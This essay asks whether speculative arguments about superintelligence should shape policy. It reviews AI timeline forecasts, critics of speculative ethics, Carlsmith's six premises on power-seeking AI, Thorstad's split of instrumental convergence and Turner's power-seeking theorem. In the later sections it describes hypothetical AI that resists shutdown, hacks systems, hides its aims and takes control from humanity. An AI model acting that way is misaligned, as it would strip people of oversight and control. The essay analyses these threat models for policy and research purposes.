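# Speculative Arguments About Superintelligence as a Basis for Policy

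## What a speculative argument is and how it reaches policy

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Nobody has built one, but philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, forecasters, computer scientists and the heads of AI companies have argued for years about what one would do. Many of them conclude by advising governments to build it soon, delay it or ban it. Each of these arguments depends on at least one claim that nobody can yet check.

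An argument is speculative when at least one of its essential premises concerns conditions nobody has observed and is supported mainly by reasoning, analogy or extrapolation. Governments act on such arguments all the time, so the label is not a criticism. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) compared judging claims about AI to predicting whether China will invade Taiwan, where nobody can prove the answer either way and leaders have to rely on assumptions and inferences. He thought leaders were much worse placed to judge the claims about AI, because the media and investors reward hype.

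Speculative arguments often borrow from measured trends, forecasts, scenarios and thought experiments, which are easy to confuse. A measured trend records what has already happened. For example, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the longest software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) puts the figure for 80% success at 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Both figures describe what models have done, though one can dispute how well the tasks represent real work.

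A forecast gives a date or probability for something that has not happened, and deriving one from a trend requires assumptions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge how weak these assumptions can be. They had used METR's figures to predict when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They concede that it is unclear what task length corresponds to that point, or whether any finite length does. They add that people disagree strongly about how sharply the trend will steepen, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

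A scenario is a single imagined course of events, told in detail. The best known in this field is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", based on roughly the same premises. Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified in a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. A thought experiment makes no claim about likelihood. Someone can test a moral principle by asking whether it would be wrong to switch off a machine wiser than all of humanity, without believing that anyone will ever build it.

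### From premises to a recommendation

A speculative argument about policy may use any of this material, but it has to end in advice. To do so, it needs factual premises about what will or could happen, a value premise about what is good or bad, and a decision rule that connects these premises to an action. In an invented example, an adviser tells a minister the following.

1. Companies may build a superintelligence within ten years.
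2. Once a superintelligence runs the national power grid, nobody will be able to take the grid back.
3. Losing control of the grid for good would be a disaster for the country.
4. When a step could bring a disaster that nobody can undo, a government should forbid the step until somebody shows it to be safe.
5. So the government should now ban AI systems from controlling the grid.

The first two lines are factual premises, the third is the value premise and the fourth is the decision rule. Changing "ten years" to "twenty" would make the ban less urgent but not pointless, whereas the ban would be pointless if engineers could always take the grid back. A premise is load-bearing if removing it or modestly changing it reverses or destroys the conclusion. The second line is load-bearing, and the adviser has no observations to support it.

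The conclusion also depends on the decision rule, which is easier to miss. The fourth line is a strict version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has established a harm. A minister could accept every fact and value in the argument and still reject the ban because they preferred to maximise expected value (the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability). That minister would want to know how probable the disaster is and how much a better-run grid is worth, and might approve a trial.

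The first four lines do not explain why the ban should come now, or why it should cover today's software as well as a superintelligence. The adviser must be assuming that a later, narrower law would come too late, which is another unstated factual premise.

A claim about what a superintelligence would do could be true even if no company ever builds one. Working out what follows from a supposition is respectable, and much of philosophy consists of it. But before acting on such a claim, policymakers need some reason to think that the supposition will or might come true. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann gave the name "if and then" to reasoning that begins with a merely possible technology, stops treating it as hypothetical, and concludes that its consequences need action today.

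Kokotajlo and colleagues said in 2025 that their scenario, *AI 2027*, aimed at predictive accuracy and was "not a recommendation or exhortation". In November 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a new forecast that did include policy advice. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that if an AI able to replace human AI researchers is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally across the whole industry and then by international agreement.

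They keep the "if" and offer evidence for it. But the recommendation also depends on the other premises they list: that companies are not on track to align such a system (to make it pursue the goals its makers intend), that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave everyone in an extremely bad position, and that China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Most of their post is evidence about the speed of progress, which supports none of these premises, so a reader who accepted every date in it would still need separate reasons to want a pause.

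### The dispute over dates

Writers used to treat arguments about superintelligence as arguments about the far future. People now disagree about whether they still are, and their answers also depend on which milestone they are asked about.

Lifland and colleagues mainly forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. All the forecasters on the project now think this will likely happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

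Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

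Comparing 2027 with 2050 exaggerates the disagreement, because a machine could replace the staff of an AI laboratory long before anyone sold one that could do every desk job in the economy at a tolerable price. A company might also keep its best system to itself, and that system would not meet the institute's test however able it was. But the two groups also disagree about more than definitions. An AI that beats *top* experts at virtually all tasks is more skilled than one at the 90th percentile, and the AI Futures forecasters put the chance of such an AI before 2028 at about one half. The experts' figures imply only a roughly 20% chance of the institute's milestone by 2039.

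Timing may explain part of the difference. The panel answered in the spring, before METR published the report that most influenced the AI Futures forecast. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

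People with shorter timelines have recently been more accurate about AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. The institute's own survey contains an example of underestimation. Its panel expected METR's 80% measure to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but the Mythos preview had nearly reached that before the survey closed.

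I would not lean too hard on the 2027 date even so.

The AI Futures forecast relies on an estimate for one company. Its earliest result, a median of February 2027, comes from the same model that had just been badly wrong, using only the runs that match METR's estimate. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Some of these depend on staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, which the forecasters admit may be too optimistic. They call their analysis of what went wrong with the model highly preliminary.

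Superintelligence is a step beyond an automated researcher, and predicting it requires something like the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will grow rapidly in ability until it far exceeds human intelligence. Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson that puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if better software alone can keep the acceleration going. Nobody has observed this, so the premise is speculative even though the predicted date is near.

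### How the arguments reach governments

In 2023, speculative arguments about superintelligence usually reached policymakers through company leaders and open letters. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting the heads of AI companies, as O'Shaughnessy recounts. President Joe Biden described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". That November, Britain held a global AI summit centred on "safety", a theme O'Shaughnessy linked to fears of superintelligence and contrasted with privacy, labour and human rights.

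Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe a similar path into the European Union. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gathered signatures for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament. The center also helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, which would have made companies responsible for reducing the risk of catastrophe from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, but it is an especially clear example of a speculative premise in legislative language.

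Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) and criticized the bold, often unsupported claims they found. Their criticism may not apply to the arguments politicians hear, because they excluded the blogs, books and commentaries that they say dominate the debate.

By 2026 forecasters and government scientists were making the case directly. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a nearly complete speculative argument to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament.

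His main factual premise concerned recursive self-improvement, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* defines as the full automation of AI research. AI agents already write code and run experiments at AI companies, though people still set the priorities. The institute says it is uncertain how far and how fast the process will go. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Burnham told the committee that the institute believes, without being certain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

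*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) contains both the value premise and the advice. The value premise is that humans must always retain control over AI and that elected governments should shape its future. Burnham therefore wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. He doesn't state the decision rule, but it must allow governments to act on a serious possibility before anyone confirms it. Much of the compact would be worth having even if AI never automates its own development, so the speculative premise is mostly a reason to act quickly.

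In September, US President Donald Trump wrote that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On September 29 he signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that would consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that by early December he had acknowledged that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care.

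Because of the order, the US federal government now uses "super intelligence" to cover ordinary AI, including a competition for schoolchildren. Downing Street's account of Burnham's warning does not contain the term. Searching speeches or bills for the term is therefore a poor way to find the argument, since the search would return a lot of routine technology policy and miss Burnham's warning.

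## Objections to speculative ethics as a whole

Some critics reject arguments about superintelligence before examining any particular premise, because they object to drawing moral or political advice from technologies nobody has built. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, called this practice speculative ethics. He was writing about nanotechnology, which at the time seemed to make almost anything possible, and especially about "human enhancement" through brain implants, new senses and indefinitely long life. Superintelligence was a side issue for him, but he also attacked Bostrom's case for taking human-level AI seriously.

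### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Nordmann's clearest example of what he calls "foreshortening the conditional" is life extension. One can legitimately say that if we could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality reasonably soon is complicit in murder. Unlike the original, this version implies that people today have a duty to support the research, but it adds no evidence that the research will succeed.

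Nordmann found several ways writers made the step seem natural. Notes from a workshop on brain–computer interfaces reported that paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and that if progress continued at a similar rate, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan described farming and plumbing as attempts to transcend human nature, which made implants seem like nothing new. Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested that a bias towards the status quo might explain much of the opposition to enhancement. Nordmann complained that this shifted the burden of proof onto people who simply declined to prepare for an unknowable future.

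He also accused enthusiasts of confusing physical possibility with technical possibility. Something is physically possible if it does not contradict the laws of nature, but it is technically possible only if people can build it. A machine far cleverer than any human breaks no known physical law, but a government cannot infer from this whether or when anyone can build one.

Nordmann objects to if-and-then arguments because they leave out questions about the present and the past, not because they are conditional. People also said that if global warming continued, the Netherlands would be under water within a few decades. They responded by asking whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, which are questions of this kind, and nobody worked out an ethics of underwater life.

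This contrast helps sort arguments about superintelligence. A debate about how to share the wealth that a superintelligence will create assumes that the machine will exist. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) observes that leading proponents of AI also treat superintelligence as inevitable. The AI Futures Project's case for slowing down is closer to the Dutch example, because it is mostly about whether a trend will continue, and the project advises interrupting that trend. The match is imperfect because a forecast of superintelligence has to assume entirely new capabilities, which Nordmann noted that warnings about warming did not.

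### Credulity, waste and unintelligible questions

Nordmann thought if-and-then arguments were credulous and wasteful. He thought them credulous because foresight that depends on sleight of hand does not deserve to be taken seriously. He thought them wasteful because ethical concern is scarce, and people who devote it to incredible futures have less left for what is already happening. He argued that deep-brain stimulation, which relieves tremors and severe depression but can also alter a patient's mood, needed ethicists' attention more than imaginary mind-reading machines did.

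Nordmann also thought that the questions themselves made no sense. He argued that we cannot imagine being something other than what we are, so we have no standpoint from which to judge whether an enhanced humanity would be better off. For example, he thought nobody was in a position to say whether the world would be better if more people were like Gandhi.

This last objection does little to weaken warnings about superintelligence, because people can judge human extinction, or the permanent loss of self-government, by the values they already have. The objection is more of a problem for anyone who promises that a superintelligence will give us better lives than we can now imagine, because they have to explain by whose standards those lives would be better.

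The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008, mainly to the charge of waste. She called speculation a red herring and said that ethicists should concentrate on whatever does most to promote what is valuable. She argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a highly unlikely outcome if it is severe enough. She also argued that a ban on excessive speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics.

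In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) answered that people who warn against being unprepared forget the opportunity costs. Nanoethics by then had its own journal and more than a hundred papers and reports, and they thought most of it too futuristic. Nanoethicists worried about thought-reading devices but gave little attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals. Nordmann and Rip also wanted more discussion of the "quality of promises", because nobody had much incentive to check the claims made for nanotechnology or hold people to them.

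The critics are right that preparing for one danger takes attention away from other problems, but this doesn't support a general rule against speculation. Judging whether a danger gets too much attention requires estimating how likely and how bad it is and comparing it with the alternatives, which means examining the particular scenario. Roache's position requires the same estimates, and people disagree about how to weigh a very unlikely disaster.

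Later writers said that Nordmann had misunderstood what anticipation is for. *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña 2022) distinguishes four approaches to the future: predicting it, planning strategically for it, exploring alternatives, and a "critical-hermeneutic" approach in which people question together how plausible and desirable an imagined future is. Urueña agrees that anticipation can have the faults Nordmann describes when it means preparing for a future that people think they can foresee. The critical-hermeneutic approach is meant to counteract those faults.

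Urueña also relies on the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but that is also when people know least about its consequences, and by the time they know more it may be hard to change. The dilemma is a good reason for governments to think ahead, but a weaker defence of the advice they get about superintelligence. A case for building or banning superintelligence usually depends on a prediction, and Urueña and Nordmann agree most about predictions.

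### Nordmann's examples nineteen years later

Some of the futures that Nordmann found incredible remain incredible. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, wanted society to prepare for global abundance in case molecular manufacturing arrived within 20 to 50 years. That range starts in 2027, and nobody has a machine that can assemble ordinary goods from molecules. Nobody can stop human ageing either. Another of his examples, a medical test for a disease with no cure, was never very speculative, and Nordmann noted that the same problem arises with any incurable illness.

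Brain–computer interfaces are harder to classify. The workshop's hope of natural speech by 2020 was not met. But in 2023 Stanford researchers reported that an implant had let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly communicate at 62 words a minute, more than a third of the speed of ordinary conversation. The device decodes attempts to speak, so it doesn't refute Nordmann's doubt that a machine could find thoughts in the brain. Even so, Colorado extended its privacy law to neural data in 2024, so the privacy question he used as an example of foreshortening is now a practical one.

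His example about machine agency has changed even more. The futurologist Ian Pearson and others had proposed that machines should be held criminally responsible as they gained more agency. Responsibility is now a practical problem, because today's AI agents choose many of the intermediate steps in a task themselves. If an agent breaks into a computer system without being told to, a prosecutor has to decide whether to hold the developer, the customer or nobody responsible. Punishing the machine still seems unlikely, because it is unclear what that would achieve and there is usually a person or company to pursue.

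Nordmann's critique has held up worst on human-level AI. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without it rested on a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann objected that Bostrom was inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty, and said the prospect "remains incredible". Bostrom's claim would hardly be controversial today. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many people now expect artificial general intelligence within a decade and that a few think it already exists.

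Nordmann was right that ignorance is a poor basis for a forecast, but he was wrong to dismiss a conclusion because the argument for it was weak.

Nordmann also offered a test that has held up better. He said we can recognise reasonable extrapolations without comparing scenarios, for example by checking whether a vision of the future is the basis for research that someone is currently funding. Superintelligence passes, since AI companies say they are trying to build it and raise money on that basis. Someone who followed Nordmann's method in 2026 would question those companies' plans and could not dismiss the subject as science fiction.

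Some people object to worrying about superintelligence before there is evidence that it is close. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport says he will start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once somebody convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. This is a fair demand, but anyone who makes it has to keep checking whether the evidence has changed. Newport supported his doubts by saying that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations, which is no longer true.

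### Explaining the belief

Other critics try to explain why people believe in superintelligence. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) traces the belief to science fiction, religious longing, Silicon Valley ideology and commercial interest. As for commercial interest, leading AI companies warn that some developers will be unable or unwilling to build safe general AI, and conclude that only prominent companies with strong internal controls should be licensed to develop it. Grba thinks this rhetoric helps them gain a privileged position with little outside oversight.

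Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, focus on public worry. They take the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma, a quality that makes people treat a leader as having exceptional powers, and apply it to dangers. In their view, Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, has the charisma that climate change lacks. They distinguish intrinsic causes of growing worry, which provide new evidence about a threat, as a scientific report might, from extrinsic causes, such as a film with good actors, which increase worry without adding evidence. They suspect that extrinsic causes have made us worry disproportionately about superintelligence.

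The distinction is useful, but Agar and Vilaça's conclusion doesn't follow from it. To show that people worry too much about something, one has to know roughly how much worry it deserves, and they say that they offer no such analysis. They do better with their other example, the fungus that destroys civilisation in the television series *The Last of Us*, because they point out that no species in the relevant genus infects fish, amphibians or mammals. That fact, not the popularity of the series, is the reason to worry less. They also accept a referee's point that Hollywood has sometimes moved concern about climate change closer to the right level, so charisma doesn't always distort concern.

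Extinction by AI may not be a charismatic threat in the sense that matters to politicians. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that campaigns about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health.

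The origin of a belief counts against it when the same causes would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, and the believer offers no other support for it. If the head of an AI company tells investors that superintelligence is near, the statement alone is weak evidence, because the company would benefit from it either way. The company's motives matter much less if it publishes test results that outsiders can reproduce. Commercial interest also doesn't consistently favour one side. A company may want investors to think its technology will soon be immensely powerful and regulators to think it harmless, so we can't tell from its interest alone which claim is false.

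### Judging by appearances

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a related objection in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published by Idle Words. He imagines that people in strange robes come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. You question them for an hour and cannot find a flaw in their case. If you consider only the content of their argument, which he calls the inside view, you should join them. If you take the outside view, you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude that they are a cult.

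Cegłowski also had inside-view objections to particular premises, but he thought the outside view should make people hesitate even if the arguments persuaded them. He called belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0" because it has an all-powerful being, a promise of immortality, a feeling that everyone must act now, and a need for money. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended his talk in June 2026.

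In its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, accepts that looking like a crank is some evidence of being one, but says this evidence loses most of its weight once you have heard the arguments. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. MIRI thinks a useful objection should work better against false claims than against true ones. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, the outside view, which judges a claim by the record of similar claims, would have dismissed him along with every fantasist.

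The urgency and talk of extinction that make a warning sound religious are poor evidence against it, because a true warning would have them as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of warnings about the end of the world are true, and that 90% of the false ones and perhaps 80% of the true ones sound religious. Learning that a warning sounds religious then lowers the probability that it is true only from 5% to about 4.5%. If just 20% of true warnings sounded religious, the probability would fall to about 1%. If a group punishes doubters or keeps changing its predicted dates without explanation, that is stronger evidence against its warning, since people with a good case have less need to do either.

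MIRI's reply also has a weakness, because it depends on the listener being able to tell good arguments from bad ones. Cegłowski described himself as "an incredibly persuadable person" who used to drive home terrified of UFOs after hearing late-night radio. If a false argument would have convinced someone just as easily, being convinced is weak evidence that the argument is right. Many ministers are in this position when an expert briefs them for an hour on machine learning. Their best response is to find people who can check the argument and have no stake in it, because judging the advocates by their robes or talking with them for an hour can't replace that check.

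One of Cegłowski's objections is weaker now than it was in 2016. He compared AI risk to string theory because it was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Nobody can test a superintelligence, but measurements like METR's are now available, so people no longer have to judge the risk by either pure argument or appearances.

### Remote risks and present harms

Nordmann's charge of waste has become the most common political objection to discussing superintelligence. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, lists three ways talk of existential risk does damage: it diverts policy attention and funding, lets dominant companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and persuades the public to accept present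 harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

These are claims about cause and effect, and critics often assert them without evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from real harms. Both steps are doubtful. Investment could have risen because of ChatGPT, with the worry about extinction coming afterwards. More investment also does not necessarily mean less attention to harm.

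The best direct evidence concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. Participants worried much more about current harms than about catastrophe throughout.

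This also weakens Agar and Vilaça's case, which borrows the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". Studies of that idea have had mixed results. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020 and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. But the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites studies in which worry about climate change, or attention to it, did fall during the pandemic.

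However, reading a few headlines is very different from setting a government's priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Displacement is more plausible there because, while a voter can worry about two things at once, a summit has a fixed number of sessions and a regulator a fixed number of staff. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to follow hearings, budgets and appointments over several years and compare them with what would probably have happened otherwise.

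Even if speculative arguments draw attention away from present harms, that is a mistake only if the present harms deserve the attention more. The two sets of concerns also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. Some policies address both sets of concerns. The incident reports and independent checks in Burnham's proposed compact, for example, would help people whom ordinary AI systems had already harmed. A licensing scheme that only the largest companies could satisfy would be more likely to produce the trade-off that critics fear, particularly if it took up the time of officials who would otherwise enforce privacy or competition law.

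## Clear exposition: premises that can be found and checked

Readers have to examine the premises of a particular argument about superintelligence to judge whether it is good, because general objections to speculation cannot settle that. They can do this only if the author has stated the premises clearly.

An argument is clear enough to base policy on only if its terms keep one meaning throughout, readers can find the premises it depends on, and any condition on its conclusion is kept when someone turns that conclusion into advice. An argument can be pleasant to read and still meet none of these requirements. For example, a minister who hears that advanced AI will "seek power" needs to know whether the speaker means that it will keep its options open or that it will overthrow the government.

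### Six premises about power-seeking

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave one of the most explicit versions of the argument that AI could permanently take control from humanity. He was concerned with systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring great power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. Such a system need not be a superintelligence, because it only has to excel at some set of powerful tasks. Carlsmith's argument is that by 2070:

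1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways when deployed than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage (he suggests more than $1 trillion in total).
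5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith also gave each one a probability, but said he mainly hoped to make debate productive, not to promote a number.

The numbered form lets critics say exactly where they disagree. Some doubt that anyone can build such systems by 2070. Others accept every premise but the last, denying that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe because they think the world is no worse if future people never come to exist. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises and marks which premises the review examines, so readers can see which ones its evidence does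 not cover.

Carlsmith also defined his terms carefully. He counts behaviour as misaligned only if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, not misaligned. A system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during storms is misaligned but isn't seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid.

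The six premises contain no advice. Carlsmith deliberately left out what anyone could do about the risk and how work on it compares with work on other problems. Someone who cites him to support a moratorium therefore has to add a decision rule and a reason to think a moratorium would help.

### Three claims under one name

The third and fourth premises depend heavily on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as power or survival. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people use this name for claims of very different strength. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three of them:

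- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

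Thorstad uses money as an example. It would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, and most would find it unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

In 2012, Bostrom defined instrumental convergence as the claim that certain means are useful, "implying" that agents are likely to pursue them. Several later definitions mention only usefulness. An argument that switches between these two senses fails the test of keeping one meaning. Almost anyone will agree that power is useful for most goals, and a careless reader may then think they have also agreed that a capable AI would try to take over.

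Carlsmith mostly avoids this mistake. His version of the thesis is conditional. If a system of the kind he describes plans strategically in pursuit of flawed objectives, we should expect it, by default, to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. That is close to Goal Pursuit, and he leaves the catastrophe to a separate premise. He warns that people might mix up weaker and stronger notions of planning at different points in the argument, and says this step is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

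The argument may also not need Thorstad's strongest claim. Carlsmith's fourth premise is about *some* deployed systems, and his fifth is about their combined effect. People could lose control to thousands of systems that each took a little power, even if none of them sought to control the world. But anyone who relies on this possibility must still explain why modest power-seeking would add up to permanent disempowerment rather than a series of expensive incidents.

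Carlsmith's basic reason for expecting power-seeking is that power is, almost by definition, useful for achieving objectives. He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to seize and lock away ramps that the seekers could have used. He also considers the objection that most people are not especially hungry for power. He replies that few people try to start a billion-dollar company, because the effort is rarely worth it, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If restraint depends on how hard power is to get, a very capable AI might show less restraint.

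The cheque example is a good answer to anyone who thinks only unusually ambitious people want power. It doesn't answer the bank robbery example, because collecting a cheque harms nobody, and Thorstad had already supposed he would get away with the robbery. The disagreement is over whether an AI would have other values that restrained it when power was easy to get and taking it would harm other people.

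Thorstad sees no good argument that a superintelligence would lack values that would stop it from disempowering people. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would not threaten anyone. To be dangerous, a system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed the harm to them. Known failures of training fall well short of this. One agent trained to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests, but it was a very simple system. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

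That conversation is weak evidence. Carlsmith already expected advanced systems to understand what people want, and thought the hard part was getting them to pursue it for its own sake. A system that understood morality but didn't care about it could have given the same answer as GPT-4o. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would gain nothing by telling them.

In the later *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith considers AIs for which attempting a takeover is rational and has a realistic chance of success. He asks whether the AI can plan in the right way, whether its goals are of the right kind, and whether its incentives as a whole favour the attempt. Thorstad's bank example concerns the last question, since he has an incentive to rob the bank but stronger reasons not to.

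### A theorem about keeping options open

Some researchers have tried to replace such informal reasoning with proof. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which studies Markov decision processes. These are simplified worlds with a finite number of states, where what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time.

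They defined the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the agent gives more weight to future rewards. V* is the greatest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s, because the agent cannot change its current state. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

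Turner's online explainer, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, gives a simple example. An agent can eat candy, eat chocolate or hug a friend, and its choice is permanent. If each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that can pick the best of the three gets 3/4 on average. It has more power than an agent with only one available outcome, which gets 1/2 on average.

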